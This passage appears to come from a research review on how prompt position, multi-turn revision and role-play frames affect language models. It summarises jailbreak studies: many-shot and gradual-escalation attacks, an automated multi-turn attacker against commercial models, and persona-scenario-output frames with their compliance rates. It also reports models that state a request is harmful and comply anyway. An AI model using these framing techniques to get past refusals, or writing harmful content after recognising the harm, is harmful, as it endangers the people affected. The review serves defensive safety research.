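Position also affects how well models detect harmful material. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three open models by asking them which sentences in a numbered list were toxic, offensive or hateful. The sentences were unrelated and came mostly from social media. The models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of the list, although in longer lists they sometimes did about as well in the middle.

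A low rate of harmful responses can mean that a model overlooked harmful text rather than declined to act on it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examined models doing harmless tasks on text that contained harmful material. Most of them, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, produced harmful responses most often when the material was in the middle of the text. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced them less often when the material was in the middle than when it was at the beginning, but only because they skipped the middle.

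The closest experiment to moving a frame moves a safety example instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied attacks that fill a prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before making the real request. As a defence, they inserted one example of a harmful question followed by a refusal. They also tried it against attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of harmful requests:

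| Position of the refusal example | Many harmful examples | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| At the start | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| In the middle | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| At the end, after the request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

This is a strong recency effect, since the same example made little difference at the start of the prompt but stopped almost all the attacks at the end. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another, so the example didn't simply make the model refuse everything.

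However, the last position is both the farthest from the start and the only one where the refusal comes after the harmful request, directly before the model's answer. A test with the example at the end of the attack but before the request would have separated the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues didn't report one.

In a causal model, later text can't change the internal state of an earlier request. This is also a problem for their explanation of the effect, because they suggest that the added refusal pushes the request's state back towards refusal. The example can influence the answer only through its own states and those of later tokens.

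Given this result, a developer could add a reminder after the user's text. The result is weaker evidence that reminders work at the start, where developers usually put their instructions. If late text is so effective, an attacker who controls the end of a prompt may also benefit.

None of these studies moves an adversarial frame, such as a role or a story, between the start and end of a prompt. Moving one is harder than moving a passage of evidence, because the order can change what the prompt means. Stage directions before a request make it part of the play, but the same directions after it could look like an attempt to disguise something the person has already asked for plainly. In a fair test, the prompts would therefore need to state which text the frame covers, so that this stays the same in both orders. The test would also need versions with no frame and with a harmless frame of the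 same length, to separate the effect of the frame's position from the effect of the request's position.

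## Do models recover when later turns contradict earlier ones?

In a conversation, some of the text a model has to revise is its own, because each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next turn. If the model guesses wrongly in its first reply, that guess is still in the prompt when the user supplies the detail that rules it out.

### Guessing early

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how much harm such guesses do. They split each of 600 complete requests from existing tests into pieces that together carried the same information. In one request, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, a simulated person first asks only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds at most one fact per turn.

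Suppose a person says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, then adds in a later turn that 8 melt every hour. A model that answers before the later turn will probably divide 60 by 20 and get three hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The new fact contradicts the model's assumption that nothing melts, but not anything the person said earlier.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks: code, database queries, commands for other software, maths problems, table captions and document summaries. Splitting the requests across several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. When the models got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In tasks with a right answer, models also had several attempts in the split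 conversations instead of one, because each conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly.

Laban and Hayashi ran each model on each request ten times. They call the 90th-percentile score aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles unreliability. Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. A good run and a bad run on the same split request typically differed by about 50 points. So the models could often do the task in conversation, but success depended heavily on how the conversation went.

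In the code and maths tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that early guesses cause failure, since models may guess earlier on some kinds of request than on others. But the models' answers also grew longer with each attempt, and even their correct programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete requests. The models seem to have patched old answers instead of starting again, much as readers repair one part of a garden-path sentence and keep the rest of the misreading.

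Better evidence comes from restating the request. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model got the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each turn repeats all the pieces so far | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In the third row, the final message contains everything the model needs, just as the single message does. The models still scored 18 and 14 points lower than in the first row, so the earlier conversation must have interfered. A complete and correct restatement recovered only about half of the loss, and some of that gain may come from having one more attempt.

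These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists in some newer ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three older models. Splitting the requests lowered average scores by 14 to 22 points, with the smallest drop for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Lost ability or misread intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, explain the drop differently. Training rewards models for being helpful, they argue, so it is reasonable for a model with half a request to answer what a typical person would have meant. The simulated person then adds another detail without objecting to the guess, and the model treats this as approval. Liu and colleagues separate the task from the problem of working out what the task is:

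P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation), summed over the possible intents

In their account, the probability of finding the right intent falls, while P(answer | intent), the ability to carry out a clearly stated task, stays about the same. For example, a model that solves 92% of clearly stated tasks but identifies the right task only half the time would score about 46%, assuming it always fails when it has the wrong task.

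GPT-5.2 had similar results, averaging 48.5% on split requests and about 91% on complete ones. (The paper reports 92.7% for complete requests, but its four task scores average 91.1%.) Liu and colleagues then added a mediator, a model that rewrites the whole conversation as one clear request before the main model answers. This raised GPT-5.2's average on split requests to 72.6%. With GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the average from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a system for storing and retrieving facts raised it only to 56.5%, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

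However, the mediator's success doesn't show that misread intent is the cause, because the mediator both clarified the intent and removed the model's old guesses. It had to use only what the person had said and ignore the model's replies, and the main model then worked from the rewritten request.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because people's messages leave out necessary information. In these tests, the early turns do leave out information, but the person has supplied all of it by the last turn, and the same models do well when they get the same information as a list.

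Training can close most of the gap on at least some tasks. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait or ask when details were missing. They then trained each model to give the same final answer in a conversation as it would if it received the same information in one message. On maths problems, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This supports the view that the models already had the ability. But a model that has learned to wait makes fewer wrong guesses, so the result is weaker evidence that it can give up a guess it has already made.

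To remove the model's old guesses, Li and colleagues replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged," left the person's messages unchanged, and had the same model answer the final turn again. In tasks with right or wrong answers, this turned 50.9% of 595 failures into successes, but also 14.7% of 1,329 successes into failures. The success rate rose from 69% to 75%. This net gain is a better measure of the effect than the 50.9%, because rerunning an unchanged conversation would also flip some results in each direction.

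In a smaller comparison, replacements as long as the original replies gave almost the same benefit, so the gain doesn't come merely from a shorter prompt. The effect depended strongly on the task, with scores rising by 22 points for software commands but falling by 13 points for code, perhaps because earlier drafts contained useful work. Erasing everything a model has written may therefore remove useful material, as deleting a whole outdated record can.

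### Finding the turn that went wrong

A more selective repair would replace only the reply that caused the failure. Li and colleagues tested this on 237 conversations in which splitting the request had clearly lowered the score. They replaced one reply at a time and regenerated the replies after it. Of the 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, 48.4% had at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. Each conversation got about six attempts, one for each reply, which raises that percentage.

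On average, replacing a reply helped in 31.5% of positions, hurt in 10.8% and changed nothing in the other 57.7%. A reply's distance from the final message had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it, so a rule such as "delete the latest reply" wouldn't work.

Readers can often tell where they misread a garden-path sentence from how it fails. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a system that uses failures in conversation in a similar way. In the paper's example, a person booking a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. The person rejects the flight it then offers, which shows that something is wrong but not which recorded requirement caused the problem.

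Loci works out which requirements would have to be wrong for each flight the person might want. Suppose the assistant has also recorded that the flight must be nonstop and cost under $300, and that each recorded requirement has a 0.9 chance of being right. A flight's weight is then found by multiplying together 0.9 for each requirement it meets and 0.1 for each one it breaks. The flights and figures here are invented.

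| Remaining flight | Requirement it breaks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, nonstop, $250 | Time | 0.081 |
| Evening, nonstop, $280 | Time | 0.081 |
| Afternoon, one stop, $220 | Nonstop | 0.081 |
| Evening, one stop, $200 | Time and nonstop | 0.009 |

The weights add up to 0.252. The probability that the time requirement is wrong is the share belonging to flights that break it:

(0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 ≈ 0.68

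The probability is 0.36 for the nonstop requirement and 0 for the price. The two positive values add up to more than 1 because the last flight would make both requirements wrong. Loci deletes a requirement when this probability is high, asks the person to confirm it when the probability is moderate, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on conversations with planted errors. At the highest error rate, the item Loci ranked as most likely to be wrong was in fact wrong in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method. In free-form conversations where errors arose naturally, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer.

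Loci would be hard to apply to a frame such as a play or a role. It needs a list of everything the person might want and a record of how each turn narrowed that list. A frame affects how the model should interpret every sentence, which is difficult to reduce to such a list. Loci also relies on the person to confirm requirements honestly, and someone using an adversarial frame has no reason to do so.

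### When advice contradicts an answer

In the split requests, whatever the person adds later is true, so a model is never wrong to believe it. Advice may be right or wrong, so a single experiment can measure both stubbornness and excessive yielding. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B and four-option exam questions.

Ni recorded the model's answer to each question, then asked the question again with a note in which another participant named one of the options, sometimes with reasons. In some versions, the model's recorded reasoning and answer came before the note, presented either as the model's own previous turn or as a quotation from another participant. The table covers 100 questions that the model had answered correctly only some of the time in earlier checks.

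| | No earlier answer shown | Shown as the model's own | Shown as someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers lost** | | | |
| No advice | 5.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Wrong advice | 27.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Wrong advice with reasons | 40.2% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| **Wrong answers corrected** | | | |
| No advice | 21.4% | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| Correct advice | 80.2% | 23.3% | 44.8% |
| Correct advice with reasons | 95.0% | 71.4% | 80.0% |

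When the prompt left out the model's earlier answer, the model abandoned many right answers after wrong advice. Including the earlier answer almost eliminated this loss when the advice came without reasons and halved it when the advice came with reasons. But it also made the model more likely to keep wrong answers. Correct advice without reasons fixed 80.2% of wrong answers when the prompt left out the earlier answer, but only 23.3% when the prompt included it as the model's own turn.

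Part of that difference exists even without advice, because the model is less likely to correct itself when it can see its old reasoning. After Ni subtracted the changes the model made without advice, seeing the earlier answer still reduced the benefit of an unexplained correction by 40 points. When the correction came with reasons, the reduction was no longer reliable.

Ni found no difference in how well right answers were protected when the earlier text was attributed to a different author, although a difference of about five points remains possible. So the model doesn't seem to keep an answer because the answer is its own. Supporting reasoning in the prompt may be enough to make the model keep it.

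In another experiment, Ni varied the note's position in the prompt, using questions that the model almost never got wrong without the note. A bare false claim did the most harm just before the model answered, causing errors on 21.7% of questions, compared with 10.9% in the system message (the instructions that precede the user's text). A note with false reasons did more harm when it came earlier. It caused errors on 67.2% of questions at the top of the user's message, before the question, and on 40.4% after the options. A confident note from the session's organiser, with false reasons and placed before the question, raised the error rate from 0.9% to 90.0%.

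This resembles an opening frame that affects how a model processes everything after it. But one-way attention can't be the whole explanation, because it would give an early unsupported claim the same advantage as an early argument.

Ni tested only one model, and models differ greatly in how readily they change their answers when a later message contradicts them. Ni cites work by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's right answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Another AI model disputed 11.2% of the official answers it checked. On the questions whose official answers it accepted, including the earlier reasoning protected less, and it no longer reliably protected against an argued note when the reasoning appeared as the tested model's own.

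### Too yielding or too stubborn?

An experiment by Qu and colleagues with six simulated peers suggests that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers disagreed with one another and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer, an increase of 47 points. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers disagreed and 51.5% when all six gave the right answer, an increase of 19 points.

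The baseline exaggerates the difference. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most votes. Switching to six wrong votes is therefore a larger change than switching to six right ones. The final rates of 62.9% and 51.5% are much closer.

Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers in their study gave no reasons. In Ni's experiment, reasons greatly increased corrections when the model's earlier answer was in view. Peers who gave reasons might therefore be better at correcting models, but also at misleading them.

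General instructions to think harder didn't solve the problem. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong. Asking them to reflect on their answers made them less likely to change those answers at all.

A model can also revise in the right direction and still end up with a worse answer. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients and had it estimate each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, with new estimates as the patient's condition changed. When they altered the latest breathing measurements, the estimate moved in the right direction in 87% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the change. Stronger evidence produced larger revisions.

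Yet showing the model its own previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46.2% of cases and more accurate in 30.3%. Zeng and Zhang then kept the measurements fixed and varied only the previous estimate they supplied. Changing it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points.

Some influence is reasonable, because an earlier estimate can carry information about the patient's history, and the model had no information showing that the researchers had made these estimates up. Its predictions were also poor without any earlier estimate, scoring 0.545 on a standard measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, including the previous estimate increased the average error in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

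Two models, or one model at two moments, can give the same answer but need very different amounts of evidence to change it. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and sees one head in two tosses. A standard calculation puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. It also gives 50% after 20 heads in 40 tosses. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

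Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to measure how firmly nine open models held their estimates. They gave each model 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and then added new ones. An ideal reasoner would weight the old evidence as 64 tosses in both formats. The models weighted it as 20 to 53 tosses when it was a list and 9 to 151 when it was a count, and the largest models were no closer to 64. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the weight was 58 to 67 tosses in both formats.

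A model's current answer is therefore a poor predictor of how much evidence would change it. This suggests that a page of stage directions and a one-line summary of them could produce the same reply at first, but a later turn cancelling the frame could override one more easily than the other.

### Taking back an answer without being asked

A model may also have enough information to reject its own answer before anyone challenges it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." After a model gave a wrong answer such as "Hillary Clinton", they let it continue writing to see whether it would take the answer back. They kept only errors that the model contradicted when asked separately where the politician was born.

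The models took back 11% to 26% of their wrong answers on questions of this kind, and 1.5% to 15% on questions that asked for a celebrity's child. They rarely took back right answers.

To find out why, Yang and Jia used unrelated questions to train probes that distinguish right answers from wrong ones based on a model's internal states. On the models' own answers, the probes predicted whether a model would retract an answer much better than whether the answer was correct. The models often had internal states typical of correct answers just after writing an answer that they would have rejected in a separate conversation.

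When Yang and Jia shifted those states towards "incorrect" at the end of an answer, the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, right and wrong combined. When they shifted them towards "correct", the models retracted almost none. A model can therefore fail to use knowledge that contradicts what it has just written. Asking it about the mistake in a fresh conversation would overestimate how likely it is to revise its answer in the original one.

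All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which often correct mistakes mid-response, so the low rates shouldn't be applied to those models.

### Adversarial conversations

In all these experiments, the later text was meant to help the model, test it or change its answer to an ordinary question. An attacker instead uses later turns to obtain something the model has refused. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, measured this on a small scale by having one model attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacking model tried five harmful requests on each, in 15 separate conversations of up to ten turns.

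The model complied with a harmful request in four conversations. In three, it complied on the first turn. In the fourth, it complied on the second turn, after the attacker reframed a request it had refused, so later text led the model to abandon a correct reading.

The first turn succeeded in 3 of 15 conversations. If each later turn had been as effective, about ten of the other twelve should have succeeded by turn ten, but only one did. The opening frame therefore seems to have mattered more than gradual pressure in these conversations. The models that resisted also tended to refuse more firmly as the conversation went on. This may be because a refusal already in the conversation protects later refusals, as a right answer in the prompt protected later answers in Ni's results.

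The attacker may also have been bad at long conversations. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single-turn examples, and in development it tended to drift from its goal over many turns. It also refused to produce an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini. A better attacker might have gained more from persistence. Gradual escalation usually worked against Llama-3.1-8B in the experiment with refusal examples, although Llama is a much weaker model.

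With only four successes, three of them on the first turn, the true share of first-turn successes could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The experiment also had no matching conversations that opened with the same requests in plain words, so it can't show whether the frame caused the three first-turn successes or the models would have complied anyway.

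## Role-play: why a model may recognise harm and still comply

To find out whether a role-play frame makes a model comply, researchers have to give the model the same harmful requests with and without the frame. If the frame is responsible, it could hide the harm, so that the model processes a dangerous request as a harmless line in a story. Or the model could recognise the harm and answer anyway, because the frame keeps that recognition from affecting the answer.

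A prompt that hides its harm would resemble a garden-path sentence, because the model would misread it at first and need to revise that reading. If the model has already recognised the harm, it has no misreading to revise, and a later reminder that the request is harmful adds little information.

### How role-play became an attack

Developers train some models to play roles, and role-play attacks exploit this ability. Chowdhury and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Shah and others used personas to get past refusals. In the same year, Wei and others argued that jailbreaks exploit conflicts between a model's training objectives, such as following instructions and avoiding harm. Other groups placed harmful requests inside fictional scenarios. In 2024, Jin and others automated the writing of jailbreak prompts with GUARD, in which several language models play roles together.

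Training models to abandon every unpleasant role would make them less useful to a novelist who needs a convincing villain. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Moral RolePlay, a set of tests based on the hypothesis that safety training already conflicts with playing villains well.

The frames in these attacks combine up to three kinds of text. A persona defines who the model should be, a scenario describes the situation in which the request arises, and output instructions specify the form of the answer.

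### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Earlier research had found a direction in models' internal states that controls refusal. Adding this direction makes a model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes refusal less likely. Researchers often assumed that the direction also represented how harmful a request was. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

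They examined the model's states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the few formatting tokens that the software adds. Some of the requests were harmful ones that the model answered or harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the states in both cases were closer to those of other requests that were equally harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those of other requests that the model treated the same way. So a harmful request that the model was about to answer resembled other harmful requests at first, but resembled accepted, harmless ones a few tokens later.

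Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction from the states at the end of the request. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To separate the two, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while models generally still answered "No" when the refusal direction was added.

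The switch to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because simply pushing a model to refuse shouldn't produce it. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, because the refusal direction might make that word more likely whatever the model's assessment of harm. In replies to a reader of their LessWrong post, the researchers acknowledged that the direction may just produce the words of a refusal rather than a deeper decision not to help.

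For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A detector based on the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of successful jailbreaks that used persuasion on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that developers use to screen text for harm. The other 25% could be detector errors, or cases where persuasion made the request seem harmless to Qwen2.

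Both kinds of failure seem to occur. *HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. It reports that jailbreaks weaken these directions before the model writes anything, and that which one they weaken depends on the type of attack. Findings about role-play therefore may not hold for every other disguise, such as metaphor or verse.

### The same requests with and without a role

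Chowdhury and colleagues studied role-play specifically. They took 520 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and 400 from another called HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. An invented pair might ask for a message that tricks a pensioner into revealing a bank password, and for one that warns the pensioner never to reveal it. The researchers then put the requests inside four role-play frames and tested four open models. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models refused, averaged over the four frames:

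| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Gemma's low refusal rates on plain requests are probably wrong. A phrase-matching rule identified refusals for every model except Qwen3, and it could miss a long refusal that also contained procedural language. In a separate run on about half of the requests, language models judged the answers, and Gemma refused 98.8% of the plain AdvBench requests.

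For Llama and the two Qwen models, the role-play prompts also lacked a short system message that the plain prompts included, so the frame wasn't the only difference between them.

The separate run avoided this problem by treating the system message the same way in every condition. It also measured harmful compliance directly. On AdvBench, the models complied with at most 4.5% of plain requests and with 86% to 97% of requests inside a complete frame. On HarmBench, they complied with 14.5% to 35.4% of plain requests and with 68% to 86% of framed ones. The frames caused most of this compliance.

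### Following the harm signal to the answer

To test whether the frames hid the harm, Chowdhury and colleagues measured how differently the models represented harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for their harmless counterparts. The result is a vector, the harmful–benign contrast. They calculated it over the tokens of the request, and again over the formatting tokens just before the model's answer. A score then compares the contrast inside a frame with the contrast for the same requests in plain form:

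score = (framed contrast · plain contrast) / (plain contrast · plain contrast)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before in its original direction, and 0 means none of the contrast is left in that direction.

Suppose each state has only two numbers. In plain prompts, the harmful requests average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), so the plain contrast is (4, 0). Inside the frame, the averages at the request are (6, 3) and (3, 2). Both have moved, but they still differ by (3, 1), and the score is

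(3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 12/16 = 0.75.

Suppose the plain contrast where the answer begins is also (4, 0), but the framed contrast there is only (0.4, 1). The score is then 1.6/16 = 0.1. The framed contrast is 27% as long as the plain one and points in a different direction. In the real models, the contrast also both shrank and changed direction.

The table gives the measured ranges for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 in the later layers. Qwen3 isn't included because it never refused inside a frame, so there is nothing to compare.

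| Requests the models refused in plain form | At the request | Where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal lost inside the frame | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, refusal kept | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, refusal lost inside the frame | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, refusal kept | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The harm scores at the request were about the same whether the refusal was kept or lost, and in Gemma and Qwen2.5 they were slightly higher on both sets when it was lost. They should have been clearly lower if the frames had worked by hiding the harm. The two outcomes differ where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call the link between the harm signal and refusal a "safety relay" and its weakening "safety-relay attenuation".

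Some frames left as few as one or two refusals to compare for certain combinations of model and requests. But the gap remained when the researchers used only frames with at least 20 kept refusals and measured both groups against the same plain contrast. The system message can't explain the pattern in Gemma, because Gemma had none in either condition.

Part of the pattern arises because later tokens can't change the states of earlier ones in a causal model. Output instructions come after the request, so they can't change its states, just as "ran" can't change the state of "deer". Only the persona and the part of the scenario before the request could have weakened the contrast there. The low score where the answer begins also partly measures the model's decision. A model that is about to answer both the harmful and the harmless request is likely to be in a similar state for both, as Zhao and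 colleagues' results suggest. Showing that these states help cause the answer requires changing them.

In role-play, the early states contain a correct signal of harm that has too little influence on what follows. This is nearly the reverse of a lingering misreading after a garden path, where the early states for "the deer" contain a wrong analysis that keeps influencing later text. Revising the early reading would therefore fix the misreading but not the compliance in role-play, where the early assessment of harm was right.

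### Eight versions of a frame

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested which parts of a frame matter, by including or leaving out the persona, the scenario and the output instructions in all eight combinations. These are averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both sets of requests and all four frames:

| Parts of the frame | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
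| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Output instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and output instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and output instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The complete frame produced 80.2% harmful compliance, compared with the roughly 36% expected from adding the parts' separate effects, so the parts reinforce one another. The persona added about 4 points on its own but 31 when the scenario was already present.

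Models refused prompts that combined a persona with a scenario at almost the same rate as prompts that combined a scenario with output instructions. Harmful compliance was 15 points lower for the persona–scenario prompts, because more of the answers were neither refusals nor useful for causing harm. Refusal rates alone would not have shown this difference.

These results don't fit a simple account in which the model commits to a role at the start and can't leave it. The persona comes first in the prompt, yet it had the smallest effect on its own. The output instructions come after the request and had the largest effect. But these parts differ in content as well as position, so a fair test of early commitment would be to move the same persona from the start of the prompt to the end.

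With Qwen3 included, adding output instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points, and adding a scenario to output instructions raised it by 38.4. The judges marked about 16% of answers as uncertain. Even if every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable direction, both effects would still be positive, at about 18 and 10 points. The 12.4-point effect of adding a persona to the other two parts might not remain positive with such errors.

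### Restoring the signal

If the weak contrast where the answer begins helps cause compliance, strengthening it should restore refusals. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding the missing part of the contrast to the models' states at that point, without changing the prompt. On AdvBench requests the models had stopped refusing, the most effective version of this edit restored 100% of refusals in Llama for every frame. Depending on the frame, it restored 92% to 100% in Gemma and 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5. Removing the contrast from plain requests weakened refusal.

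So these states influence refusal. But the researchers reported results from the best of many settings and tested each edit on the same requests they used to build it, so the edits would probably succeed less often on new requests. In Qwen3, the best edit restored nearly every refusal under two frames and almost none under another.

A model that refuses more often doesn't necessarily distinguish harm better. In a further experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues fixed their settings in advance and used a separate set of 258 request pairs, although many of those requests had also appeared in their earlier analyses. The prompts had a scenario and output instructions but no persona. They shifted the states away from the effect of the scenario and applied the same edit to the harmless counterparts.

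| Model | Change in harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused before the edit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | 0.4% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | 1.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The models with the largest reductions in harmful compliance also refused harmless requests most often. In Gemma, the edit seems to have mainly made the model more likely to refuse requests in general.

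A narrower change did better on this measure. Attention runs as several parallel processes, called heads. Under one frame, the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads in Llama with their outputs for the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusal of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points.

The narrower change is not ready to use as a defence because it requires a second copy of the prompt with the scenario already removed. It is also unclear what the heads do. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it, but swapping the heads' outputs between different wordings of the same kind of instruction also changed compliance.

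When the harmless requests were placed inside the scenario and output instructions, the judge labelled 32% to 43% of the unedited answers as harmful, depending on the model. Chowdhury and colleagues couldn't determine whether the models had drifted into harmful content, had written ambiguous material about security, or had been misjudged. If the drift is real, a frame can lead a model to write harmful content in response to a harmless request, as well as stop it from refusing a harmful one. That would be closer to a misreading than anything else in this experiment, because the model would be answering the frame instead of the request.

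### Does the pattern hold in other models?

All four models are small by current standards, and the frames are in English. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested one frame on Llama-3.1-70B, where it raised harmful compliance on AdvBench from 2.5% to 34.2%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 82.2% of a subset of those requests under the same frame. The two runs were judged differently, but the size of the gap suggests that the larger model resisted better. When the larger model did comply, its scores showed the same pattern, falling from 0.74 at the request to 0.07 where the answer begins.

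Automatically generated frames modelled on GUARD also produced the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Each model was tested on 50 requests, and at least one of three such frames succeeded on 46% to 62% of them, depending on the model.

These measurements require access to internal states, so nobody outside the companies can take them on the strongest commercial models, though behaviour gives a partial check. In Owiredu-Ashley's 15 conversations with three commercial models from late 2025 and early 2026, an attacker using reframed requests succeeded four times. Newer models may therefore refuse more reliably when they recognise harm, but those conversations can't show whether the remaining failures have the same cause.

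### Models that write down the harm and continue

We can see whether a reasoning model mentions the harm before it answers. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) compared seven open reasoning models with six ordinary ones. Both groups were almost perfect at identifying harmful requests when asked to, but only the reasoning models often gave harmful answers to them.

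In and colleagues attribute compliance despite recognised harm to a habit from training on mathematics and code, where the model restates the problem and then solves it without considering whether it should. When they prompted models to consider the user's intent first, the rate of harmful answers was still substantial. In one case, the model S1-3B wrote that a request for a sexist email was unethical, then wrote the email anyway with a note that it didn't condone such behaviour.

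The two groups of models may differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the routine is the cause. It does show that a model can recognise harm and still not refuse, even when the request has no role-play frame. A role-play frame may therefore exploit an existing weakness.

Similar behaviour occurs in role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Qin and others, *Knowing-but-doing*, which found that models playing roles sometimes complied even though their reasoning acknowledged the safety risks. The paper's subtitle describes this as moral disengagement, psychologists' term for the ways people excuse acts that violate their own standards. The comparison with people describes the pattern but doesn't show that a model goes through a similar process.

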